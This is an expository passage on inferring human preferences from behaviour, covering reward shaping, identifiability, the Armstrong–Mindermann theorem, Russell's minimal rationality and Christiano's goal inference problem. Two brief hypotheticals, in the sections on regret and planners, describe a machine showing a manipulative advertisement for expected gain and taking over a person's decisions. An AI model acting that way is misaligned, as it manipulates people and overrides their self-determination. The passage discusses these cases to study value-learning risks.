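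Suppose now that Nora chooses exactly as the softmax describes, and that the observer has unlimited data and knows where every action leads. He still can't work out her rewards. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell were looking for extra rewards that would help a machine learn faster without changing which policy was best. They found that it is always safe to replace r with

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

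where Φ, the potential, can be any function that gives each state a number, with zero for the end of the episode. Researchers call this potential-based shaping. It works like a deposit in reverse: the agent receives a state's potential on the way in and pays it back on the way out. Over a whole episode these payments cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent pays whatever it does. Every plan's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the agent has no reason to behave differently.

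This is convenient for training a machine, but it leaves Nora's observer with too many explanations of her behaviour. Suppose her true reward is 1 for giving and 0 for everything else. Set Φ to 10 for the reminder and 0 everywhere else. Saying "later" leads to the reminder, so its reward rises from 0 to 10, while the reward for the reminder falls to −10. Under these new rewards, Nora loves putting people off and hates the emails that follow, but the total for saying "later" is still 0 and the total for giving is still 1.

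If we instead set Φ to −1 for the thank-you note and zero elsewhere, the reward moves from giving to the note. Under this reward function, Nora gives in order to be thanked.

| | Likes giving | Likes delay, hates reminders | Likes thanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying "later" | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Giving | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reminder | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Thank-you note | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total for "later" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
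| Total for giving | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total for "later" if everyone gets the note | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Total for giving if everyone gets the note | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three Noras give 73 times out of 100, but they would behave differently if the charity stopped sending reminders and sent everyone the thank-you note, whether or not they gave. The Nora who likes giving would still give 73 times out of 100. The Nora who likes thanks would give half the time, since she would get the note either way. The Nora who likes delay would say "later" almost every time and give about once in 8,000 requests. An observer who had learned the wrong column would have predicted Nora's behaviour perfectly before these changes, but not after them.

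Van der Laan and colleagues show that under the softmax, with known transitions and a known discount factor, every reward function that fits the person's policy differs from her true one only by shaping with some potential. The observer is therefore missing one number for each state. With 100 states and five actions in each, he has 500 rewards to find, but the policy gives him only 400 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

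The logarithm of the policy is one reward function that fits. Nora says "later" with probability 0.27 and gives with probability 0.73, so the rewards are −1.31 and −0.31, which differ by 1, as they should. A machine could therefore fit her record perfectly by counting her choices and taking logarithms, but it would learn only how often she makes each choice.

This also means that a perfect fit is poor evidence that the model is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen has a maximum-entropy explanation. The woman who bought whichever basket was more expensive could fail the economists' test for a stable ranking, but she could fail this one only if the observer restricted the rewards she might have.

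For some purposes the observer doesn't need to know which reward function is the true one. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that all reward functions that fit the person's behaviour give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as actions have the same effects as before and the discount factor stays the same. They also give the same prediction of what the person would do if she lost an option and the remaining ones still had the same effects. An observer can use any column that fits to predict how Nora would behave if her colleague stopped accepting cards, but he needs the true one if the charity changes what happens after she gives.

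### What removes the ambiguity

Economists usually deal with the missing numbers by normalisation, which means choosing one action in each state, often doing nothing, and setting its reward to zero. The record then determines all the other rewards. For Nora, the observer might set the reward for saying "later" to zero. Once a note or a reminder arrives, all she can do is read it, so he sets the reward for reading either one to zero as well. The reward for giving must then be 1.

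That is correct if Nora likes giving and wrong if she likes being thanked, and the fit is perfect in both cases. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason, though it is more convincing in some settings than in others. They describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction online and decide after each episode whether to continue. The researchers set the reward for quitting at zero, because a reader who quits gets nothing more from the story. They then estimated what readers got from each episode, and predicted that charging for the gripping episodes and leaving the weaker ones free would raise revenue.

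The observer can also fix an average reward instead of one action's reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives a two-step method. A standard classifier estimates the probability that the person takes each action in each state, and a linear equation turns the logarithms of those probabilities into the one reward function with the required average. In medicine, for example, a researcher could take the average from separate records of how well patients did. In an experiment with 20 possible actions, the method with such records added gave more accurate rewards than methods that fixed one action's reward and used choices alone. But somebody has already scored the outcomes in these records, and a hospital is more likely to have them than Nora's observer is.

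Another approach is to restrict what the person can care about. In 2018 Justin Fu and colleagues assumed that rewards depend only on the state, not on the action, and that an action taken in a given state always has the same result. They proved that under these assumptions their method, if trained to its optimum, recovers the reward up to a constant. To test the method, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A system that had learned to imitate the original way of walking failed completely, but one that used the recovered reward learned a new way to crawl.

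The same restriction would mislead Nora's observer. If actions can't carry rewards, only the thank-you note and the reminder can explain why she gives, so he has to conclude that she cares about her emails. Rewarding only the final position may be enough for a robot that needs to cross a room, but people often also care about what they do, as when someone gives because she promised to.

Observers can also prefer simple explanations. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. They study rewards that can change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because the observer is missing a number for every state at every moment. They choose the explanation with the fewest changes in reward. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, keeping the same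 reward for as long as that reward can explain what the agent did, then switching to a new one. They prove that this always finds the smallest possible number of changes.

If Nora gave all winter and stopped in April, a sensible first guess is that she changed her mind once. That explanation is simple, but its simplicity doesn't rule out that she changed her mind twice, or that she still wanted the same things and something else in her life changed.

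### Watching the same person in several environments

The observer could collect better evidence instead of assuming more about Nora. With the original emails, he learned that giving plus the thank-you note is worth 1 more to her than saying "later" plus the reminder. Suppose he persuades the charity to send everyone the note for a while, whether they give or say "later". Her choices would then show how much giving itself is worth to her compared with saying "later". If she still gives 73 times in 100, giving is worth 1 more, and the two emails are worth the same to her. If she gives only 50 times in 100, the whole original difference came from the emails.

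Two environments may still not be enough. If both actions were worth 5 more to Nora and both emails 5 less, she would behave the same way in each experiment. To rule this out, the observer needs an environment that differs in another way, such as one where saying "later" brings no email.

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied this kind of experiment in 2016. They considered an agent that always chooses optimally and an experimenter who can keep designing new environments for it. By choosing the environments well, the experimenter can narrow down the rewards as closely as he likes, apart from their zero point and unit. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch showed in 2021 that for a softmax agent, two environments can be enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, if actions lead to sufficiently different places in each.

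They also showed that observing choices made under two different discount factors can be enough to identify the reward function in a single environment. To see why, suppose Nora sometimes ignores everything that comes later, so that γ is 0. Her choices on those days depend only on what giving and saying "later" are worth in themselves. On days when γ is 1, they depend on the emails as well, and the observer can compare the two. Such days are hard to find, because he has to know how patient she was on each of them and assume that her patience changed while her wants didn't. He could instead watch two people who differ in patience, but then he has to assume that they want the same things.

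Experiments with several environments must similarly assume that Nora's rewards stay the same when her situation changes. She also has to know about the change. If nobody tells her that the charity now thanks everyone, she will go on giving 73 times in 100 even if she only does it for the note, and the observer will conclude that she likes giving for its own sake. Her beliefs are as hard to separate from her wants here as they were in her bets on the charity's success.

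How much of this work is worthwhile depends on how the observer will use the answer. In 2023 Joar Skalse and colleagues compared different kinds of data by listing, for each, the changes to a reward function that wouldn't alter the data, and then asked which of those changes matter for a given use. Shaping does no harm if the observer only wants to recommend a policy to someone in the situation he watched, but it can do harm if he wants to build a machine that will serve her somewhere new.

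### Prediction without a unique reward

Real observers also have limited data, which adds estimation error to the ambiguity that would remain even with unlimited data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, so ten times as many demonstrations cut it to about a tenth.

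Their guarantee holds even if no choice of weights describes the person exactly, but the estimates then approach the weights that best fit her behaviour, which may not reflect what she wants. Their error measure also gives little weight to mistakes that barely affect the fit, and none to mistakes that don't affect it. An observer can therefore get very close to the best-fitting weights, by this measure, without learning anything about whether Nora likes giving or being thanked.

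Route planning is the largest test of these methods so far. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) infers what travellers want by looking at the routes they take. Drivers trade off time against distance, hills, safety and scenery, and nobody has written down how much of one they would give up for another. An earlier version of the paper, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Route Optimization*, reports 200 million states, 110 million recorded samples and a model with 360 million parameters.

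The main obstacle was computing time. Fitting the rewards means solving the planning problem again each time the weights change, and Google Research's *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* says that the road network can't be divided into pieces smaller than a metropolitan area. The researchers compressed the map and spread the work over many machines. They also combined two models of a traveller. A softmax policy handles inconsistent behaviour well but needs a lot of computing, while a planner that always takes the single best route needs little. Their algorithm has an adjustable planning horizon that sets the balance between the two.

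Google Research reports that the final system improved the route match rate by 16% to 24%. This rate is the percentage of trips in which the traveller took exactly the route the system suggests. The improvement is relative, so if the old system had matched half of all trips, a 20% gain would raise the rate to 60%. That would be a large gain for a service used worldwide, although some travellers may have been following Google's directions already, which would make their routes easier to match.

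The system could achieve this without finding travellers' true rewards. Suppose we add an imaginary 10 minutes to every road into a certain junction and subtract 10 minutes from every road out. This is potential-based shaping, and it leaves the best route between any two other places unchanged. The match rate would therefore stay the same, even though the altered rewards make the roads into the junction look terrible. The added time starts to matter if the city redirects one of those roads to bypass the junction. A planner that kept the altered rewards would still add 10 minutes to that road but never subtract them afterwards, so it would steer people away from a good road.

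In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) reviewed research on how people choose routes and plan their days. They found the same gap in the evidence, with strong results for planning on large networks but few tests of whether learned rewards predict what travellers do after a real intervention or in a different network. They warn that a reward that reproduces today's traffic may not support a credible forecast of the effects of a new toll or road closure.

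A road closure sends other drivers onto the remaining roads, which changes travel times there. A reward that fits the demonstrations may therefore fail to predict routes after a closure, though any such reward should work if the closure only removed an option. Tran and colleagues add that a flexible reward can reflect errors in the data and the absence of some alternatives, rather than drivers' preferences. If unrecorded roadworks blocked a bridge during data collection, the system could learn that drivers dislike the bridge and keep avoiding it after it reopens.

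## When the person's errors are unknown

Noisy rationality allows only for random mistakes, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. If a woman always forgets to cancel free trials, an observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that she wants the paid subscriptions. To allow for habits like this, the observer has to work out both what she wants and how she goes wrong in pursuing it from the same record of her behaviour.

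In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that an observer can't infer a person's values from behaviour alone without assuming something about how that person errs. They also argued that a preference for simple explanations wouldn't help.

### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word planner for whatever turns a person's wants into behaviour. A planner is a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and blind spots. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those wants and that way of planning would behave exactly as the person does.

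The observer is also given the person's whole policy, so he already knows what she would do in every situation and could learn nothing by watching her for longer. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the policy picks one definite action in each situation.

Their theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove the theorem, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p returns π for R, as the theorem requires.

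The argument does not need a planner that ignores its input and so hardly plans. We could instead choose one that is perfectly rational for every reward function except R, and returns π for R. Behaviour therefore excludes no reward function. It excludes only planners that could never produce the behaviour, such as one under which nobody ever gives money away.

Suppose Nora is only ever in two situations: a colleague has asked her for money, or nobody has. In each, she can give money or keep it. She gives when asked and keeps it otherwise, and the observer knows this.

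Most people would think of two explanations. Nora may want to donate in both situations but forget about charity unless somebody asks. Or she may want to keep her money in both but be unable to refuse a colleague. A good friend would set up a monthly donation for her in the first case and help her practise saying no in the second. The table shows both explanations and three stranger ones.

| Nora | Reward for giving / keeping when asked | Reward for giving / keeping when not asked | Planner |
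|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Takes the better act if asked, otherwise keeps |
| Pushover | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | Gives if asked, otherwise takes the better act |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Gives if asked, otherwise keeps, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Takes the act with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Takes the act with the lowest immediate reward |

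All five Noras behave identically. Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. In the indifferent pair, the planner is a copy of Nora's policy and the reward function always gives zero. In the greedy pair, the reward function contains the policy instead, giving her a reward of 1 for whatever she does. The anti-greedy pair reverses both the greedy pair's rewards and its planner, so Nora always does what she likes least.

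A machine that tried to satisfy these rewards would treat her differently in each case. With the indifferent pair, it would have no reason to stop her losing all her money. With the greedy pair, it would try to keep her behaving exactly as she does now. With the anti-greedy pair, it would try to get her to refuse her colleagues and give only when nobody had asked.

We can also count the explanations, using only the four reward functions under which Nora strictly prefers one act in each situation. There are four possible policies, and a planner assigns one of them to each reward function, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 planners and 1,024 pairs of a planner and a reward function. Once the observer knows Nora's policy, 256 pairs remain, 64 for each reward function. If he thought all planners equally likely to begin with, learning her policy doesn't change the probability of any reward function.

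Observing behaviour in new environments doesn't solve this problem. It helped Amin and Singh's experimenter only because he knew the agent always chose optimally. If the planner is unknown, the observer can explain Nora's behaviour in each new situation by adding something to the planner.

### The cost of knowing nothing

A machine that didn't know what Nora wanted might look for a cautious policy that could never do her much harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result about regret to show that it can't always find one. Regret is the reward someone loses by not following the best policy. Write V(π,R) for the total reward that π earns under R, and V*(R) for the most that any policy could earn. Then

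Reg(π,R) = V*(R) − V(π,R).

Whatever policy the machine chooses, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function in that environment.

To see why, take the reward function R under which the largest possible regret occurs, and its negative, −R. Whatever policy π the machine follows, its regrets under the two add up to

V*(R) − V(π,R) + V*(−R) + V(π,R) = V*(R) + V*(−R).

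When the machine's regret under R is added to its regret under −R, its own policy cancels out. The best policy for −R is the worst for R, so the sum is the difference between the best and worst total rewards under R, which is the largest possible regret. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be at least half that maximum.

Suppose the machine decides whether Nora gives when asked. One act is worth 1 to her and the other −1, but the machine has no information about which is which. If it picks the wrong one, she loses 2 compared with the better act, the worst possible result. If it flips a coin, she loses 1 on average whichever act is better, and no other method can guarantee a smaller average loss.

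Armstrong and Mindermann credit the bound to a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues about machines that observe a corrupted version of their true reward. In the conference's reviews of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper (NIPS, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, 2018), one reviewer says that applying the earlier theorem to preferences took little work, and that the result about simplicity is the real contribution. The bound concerns only the worst case. An observer who thinks Nora is much more likely to enjoy giving than to hate it can expect to do far better, but he can't have got that opinion from her behaviour alone.

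The choice between planners also matters when someone can change how a person behaves. Armstrong describes a simple agent that keeps pressing one of two buttons until an observer presses a third, marked X, after which the agent switches to the other. Even though we know the agent's entire program, we can't tell from it whether pressing X forces something like brain surgery on the agent, frees it from something like a tiresome social duty, or changes which button it enjoys pressing.

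Suppose a machine could show Nora an advertisement so effective that she would give away everything she owns. Her policy covers that situation too. Perhaps she is rational throughout and really wants to own nothing after seeing the advertisement, or perhaps her wants are unchanged and the advertisement has overridden her planner. Most people would choose the second explanation, and the machine might give it a probability of 95%, leaving 5% for the first. Say that leaving her alone is worth 10 on either explanation, while the advertisement is worth 300 if she really wants to own nothing and 0 if it overrides her planner. The advertisement then has an expected value of 15, compared with 10 for leaving her alone, so the machine shows it.

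The machine can also have a reason to take control when it is right about what Nora wants. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if she pursues her own goals badly, a machine whose only goal is to satisfy them will do better by making her decisions for her. They add that their framework doesn't capture self-determination, which most people would think was missing.

### Why simplicity does not help

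Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The observer could do the same and reject the planner that ignores its input, on the grounds that it is contrived.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly need a program about as long as the list. An observer who prefers simplicity assigns higher probability to pairs with shorter programs. This preference usually gets around proofs that learning is impossible without assumptions.

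But it doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs. The simplest pair that fits Nora produces her policy when we apply its planner to its reward function. With a few more lines of code, we can turn it into the indifferent pair, whose planner returns that policy for any reward function and whose rewards are all zero. A few lines are also enough for the greedy pair, whose reward function gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and whose planner picks the action with the largest reward. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the extra lines take 200, a degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits.

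The length of the extra lines depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the pair we'd all accept is written "0" and every other pair needs an enormous program. To exclude such tricks, Armstrong and Mindermann consider only "c-reasonable" languages, in which turning any compatible pair into a degenerate one, or reversing the signs of both its parts, adds at most c to the program's length. They prove that in any such language, the degenerate pairs are within c of the simplest pair in program length.

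According to the paper, nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable, and c only has to be a number we find small. In ordinary programming languages c is probably small, since a loop and a comparison are enough to find the largest number in a list.

They also prove that simplicity can't separate a set of values from its opposite. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so if p and R fit Nora's behaviour, −p and −R fit it too. The forgetful Nora has a double who hates giving. When a colleague asks, the double does whatever she hates most, and when nobody asks, she keeps her money. A program that finds the smallest number doesn't need to be longer than one that finds the largest, so simplicity gives the observer no reason to prefer the Nora who likes giving.

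The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs can still score well when simplicity is measured by running time as well as program length. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures because the greedy pair's program is short but slow, running Nora's policy once for every action she could take. The indifferent pair still does well, since it takes no longer to run than her policy. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs also do well if the planner can read the reward function's code and take a shortcut.

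Limiting the complexity of just the planner or just the reward function doesn't help either, because the greedy planner and the zero reward are already about as simple as possible. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow mixtures of them, such as one in which Nora is indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

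Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's informal version of the argument, notes that the proof is specific to program length and doesn't clearly extend to regularisation, the techniques machine learning researchers use to favour simpler models. He still takes the proof as a sign that those techniques would also fail.

### The step they did not prove

The proofs show that the degenerate pairs are *nearly* as simple as the simplest pair, but not that they are simpler than the right pair, which might itself be the simplest. If it is, and the observer halves a pair's probability for each extra bit, the 200 extra bits would make the indifferent pair about 10^60 times less likely than the right one. His preference for simplicity would then effectively rule out the indifferent pair. He would still have trouble ruling out Nora's double, because reversing two signs adds a few bits at most.

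Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the pair we would accept to be noticeably more complex than the degenerate ones. They call this a conjecture and offer several arguments for it.

Human errors are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A planner that describes this bias correctly has to include how strong it is for each person and product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because the indifferent and greedy Noras never make a mistake and the anti-greedy Nora makes one of exactly the same size every time.

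This shows less than it seems to. Nora's policy already specifies what she would pay for chocolate after seeing any number, so every compatible pair includes that information. The degenerate pairs leave out only the judgement that being swayed by the number is a mistake and paying more for better chocolate isn't. We need to know how much longer such judgements make a program, and we can't work that out from the complexity of human behaviour.

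They next argue that because people disagree about which behaviour is irrational, a list of such judgements contains information about whoever made it as well as about Nora. A 1984 study by Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard axioms of rational choice. The participants disagreed about what the rational answer was, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If no simple rule leads from behaviour to judgements about errors, the observer has to write those judgements into his program separately. But people also agree about many errors, and where they disagree, some of them may be wrong.

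Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for separating wants from errors. This is weak evidence that no such rule exists, since people also watched the planets for thousands of years before anyone found a simple law of gravity.

The conjecture could be false if the brain contains one part that stores wants and another that plans. The shortest description of what Nora would do in every situation might then describe those two parts, and any description of her policy that looked shorter would have to include them too. One NIPS reviewer called the corresponding assumption in the submitted version strong and unjustified, but found the reply convincing and raised the paper's score.

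### Was Kasparov trying to lose?

Stuart Russell doesn't accept that it is fundamentally impossible to learn about preferences from behaviour, though he agrees that people aren't perfectly rational. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, he gave the example of Lee Sedol, who lost games of Go to the program AlphaGo. An observer who assumed that Lee was perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose.

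Russell gives the example of Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion in the 1990s. It is logically possible that Kasparov wanted to lose every game, but that his decision-making was so perverse that he kept finding excellent moves. His celebrations would then be failed attempts to look unhappy. Like the anti-greedy Nora, he would consistently act against his own goals. Russell notes that philosophers already know the idea from Donald Davidson's work on radical interpretation, which is about how to understand a speaker from scratch.

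Russell objects that such explanations leave the word "preference" without meaning. If a player resigns whenever he could checkmate his opponent in one move, it makes no sense to say that he wants to win. Likewise, if a woman chooses a 1,000-dollar bill over a lump of coal, it would be silly to suggest that she prefers coal but is too stupid to choose it. Russell therefore proposes assuming "minimal rationality", which means that people will generally make the obvious choice when there is one. The observer can start with easy choices and use what he learns to interpret harder ones.

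Russell is surely right about Kasparov. The assumption of minimal rationality rules out the anti-greedy pair and other reversed pairs, and hardly anyone would reject it. But it is still an assumption about how wants lead to behaviour, and nobody can check it by watching Kasparov, because a Kasparov who wanted to lose but always acted against that want would make the same moves. If Russell is right that minimal rationality is part of what "preference" means, we accept it when we use the word, before observing any behaviour.

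Minimal rationality also helps less with Nora than with Kasparov. She can either give 20 pounds or keep it, which takes no calculation. If that makes the choice obvious, minimal rationality implies that she likes giving when asked and likes keeping her money otherwise. This is the greedy pair, and it excludes both the forgetful Nora and the pushover. To keep those explanations, the observer has to say the choice isn't obvious, perhaps because she finds it hard to think clearly with the colleague standing there. He could measure how hard a chess position is by how far ahead a player has to look, but he has no similar measure of how hard it is for Nora to refuse a colleague.

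Even in chess, we can't always tell what a player wants from their moves. A father playing his young daughter may try to lose but win by accident, because she misses every piece he leaves unprotected. A weak player who is trying to win could make the same moves. We can usually tell the two apart, but only because we already know how fathers tend to play with young children.

Russell called his disagreement with Armstrong "a matter of emphasis". The strange explanations didn't worry him because people infer each other's preferences all the time and do it reasonably well.

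### What people bring to the task

People can recognise someone's goal even when she fails to reach it. If Nora types a charity's bank details with two digits swapped and the payment bounces, people can still tell that she meant to send the charity money. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a system intended to do the same. It models a person as planning a little way ahead, acting, and then planning again, so it can attribute some failures to limited planning.

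That seems to contradict the theorem, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the theorem applies to people too. Since people do infer what others want, and often agree, they must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation and that go beyond a preference for simplicity. These normative assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make such an assumption when they model people as limited planners, and Russell does when he assumes minimal rationality.

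This explains why people agree, but it doesn't show that they are right. If everyone shares a false assumption about what people want, everyone will misread Nora in the same way.

It is unclear how many assumptions an observer needs. A reader of Armstrong's essay argued that a few obvious ones would be enough. That morning he had used a knife to make a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. This example, he said, counts against reward functions on which he wanted to stab himself or didn't care either way. Many such examples might rule out most of the dangerous reward functions.

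Armstrong replied that any particular wrong reward function is easy to exclude, but that a vast number of them are simpler than the right one. He thinks a programmer who gave enough examples to exclude them all would more or less have written out the right one by hand. He doubted that a few simple assumptions would be enough, and wanted to see them spelled out before he trusted them. The reader then suggested giving each pair a score that rewarded accurate predictions and penalised complexity. He also wanted the reward function to predict behaviour by itself, so that a planner couldn't account for all of it. Neither proved his case. The theorem doesn't establish how much we have to assume, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few minimal assumptions and plenty of data will be enough. Language models, which have learned from a great deal of writing about what people want, may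 be one source of such assumptions.

Looking inside a person's head could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat it, but Bob has been betting as if he holds that pair. Alice may stay in the game because she wants the money and is relying on the odds, or because she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and believes from his confidence that he will.

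If we could read the procedure Alice follows, we might be able to tell whether she wants money or Bob. If she wants money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above one half, whereas if she wants Bob, she estimates it from his behaviour and stays in if it is below one half. But we have to assume that the quantity in her head we have labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. If it represents her chance of losing, we will mistake one motive for the other.

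### What the theorem rules out

The theorem implies that an observer who allows every possible planner can't use even a complete record of what someone would do to favour one reward function over another. Preferring shorter explanations doesn't fix this on its own, because a set of values and its opposite are about equally simple. If the conjecture is also true, this preference will lead him towards the degenerate pairs and away from the right one.

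Every compatible pair predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, so the predictions don't depend on which pair is right. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a theory on which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish the two theories, but physicists don't need one, because both give the same predictions. With preferences it matters which explanation is right, because a machine may go on to satisfy them. In an example from a comment on the essay, a machine concludes that people would really like to take heroin and that their failure to try it is a mistake. It could predict their behaviour as well as a machine that concludes they are right to avoid heroin.

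*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a similar distinction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes an intentional stance, in which we treat something as having beliefs and goals to predict what it will do. Treating Nora as having preferences so that we can satisfy them is a different project, and predicting her behaviour well doesn't guarantee that we'll help her.

The theorem also allows us to learn a great deal from behaviour once we have assumed something about the planner. Suppose the observer knows that Nora thinks about charity only when someone asks her to give, and that she then does what she prefers. When she gives to her colleague, he learns that she would rather give than keep the money. When she gives nothing on a quiet afternoon, he learns nothing about her wants. If he instead knows that she can't refuse anyone, he learns nothing about her wants from the gift to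 her colleague, but he learns from the quiet afternoon that she prefers to keep her money.

### Christiano's easy problem

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a similar worry about an easier version of the problem, which he calls the easy goal inference problem. In this version, we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. We need only find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, rather than their exact reward function. Christiano thinks even this problem remains wide open, though he doesn't claim that it is impossible.

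The observer could look up many things about Nora in the table, such as what she does if she finds a leaflet when she's alone, or if the colleague asks by email. If she gives whenever anything reminds her of the charity, even in private, she looks more like the forgetful Nora than the pushover. He could also look up what she would say if he asked her directly. But to learn what she wants, he still has to decide which entries reflect her wants and which reflect a mistake, and the table doesn't contain that information.

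Christiano points out that making a model of a person more accurate, which is how researchers usually improve it, is only enough to imitate her. To make better decisions than she does, a machine must distinguish the parts of her behaviour to keep from the parts to discard. He therefore calls the model of her errors "the main affair".

Christiano doubts that anyone can write down a model of human errors, because he doesn't think people are rational agents with some noise added. The brain is a messy collection of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and the most principled answer to what it optimises may be something like "reproductive success". But it would be absurd for a machine to correct someone for having no children and giving to charity. Christiano thinks cognitive science might eventually solve the problem, but that we will more likely learn the question wasn't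 well defined.

He is more optimistic about narrow tasks, where people behave almost rationally and a simple account of their errors is roughly right. Engineers can use such an account to learn what a driver wants on the way from A to B. He doubts that they could use it to learn how somebody would want a machine to design a city or run a company.

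## What wrong assumptions about error do to the result

An observer usually knows only roughly how a person goes wrong, so his choice model is approximate, like Christiano's roughly right account of a driver's errors. Such a model is misspecified, meaning it doesn't match how the person really chooses. The values he infers from a slightly wrong model might be slightly wrong or completely wrong. Even a perfect fit to the person's behaviour doesn't show that the values are right, since the maximum-entropy method can fit almost any policy.

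### Actions, information and plans

The machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans write that an observer can be wrong about what a person is able to do, what she knows, and what she is working towards.

Suppose the observer thinks Nora could have given 5 pounds, but her colleague's card reader accepts only 20. He will conclude that she prefers giving 20 pounds to giving 5, although she never had that choice. He can also be wrong about what counts as an action. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. It is debatable whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values, but an engineer who runs the video through standard action-recognition software has already assumed an answer.

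An observer can just as easily be wrong about what a person knows or remembers. If a woman walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted a walk rather than a drink. If a man keeps forgetting his passwords, an observer who doesn't account for forgetting may infer that he intends to keep resetting them.

Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring work will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. An observer who understands her plan could predict all 100, but if he misjudges some details, he might get only 98 right. A machine that keeps whichever model predicts best would then keep the first observer's model, even though it is wrong about what she values.

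Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect that someone who understands the goal should also predict finer details, such as which chapters a student reads before an exam. But they note that similar expectations have failed before. Linguists expected sentences to have a tree structure, yet the most successful language models of the time treated text more or less as a sequence of words.

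Their most detailed example is about procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The work has a utility of −1 for her, and finishing it earns her a later reward R, which the observer wants to estimate. She waits until the last day to do it.

A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, because waiting gains her nothing. An observer who assumes Alice is rational apart from some random noise therefore treats each day she waits as evidence that R is less than 1. In Steinhardt and Evans's simulation, he is very confident after six days that she doesn't care about the task. When she finally does it, only a lot of noise can explain both the waiting and the doing, so his estimate returns to roughly where it started and he has learned almost nothing about what she wants from nine days of observation.

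They also ran a version that allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd. For example, suppose k is 1, R is 2.4, and the reward arrives the day after Alice works. Working today is worth −1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2 to her, but working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3, so she puts it off. She does the same each day until the last, when she works because 0.2 is better than nothing. The observer who allowed for this never became confident that Alice didn't care.

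### Temptation on the way to lunch

An observer who allows for such biases has more to infer from the same behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that estimates a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from her route through a small town. It considers many combinations of how much she values each restaurant, which ones she thinks are open, how steeply she discounts the future, whether she foresees her own temptations, and how randomly she chooses. Like Baker and colleagues' model of the hungry student, it gives more weight to the combinations that make her route likely.

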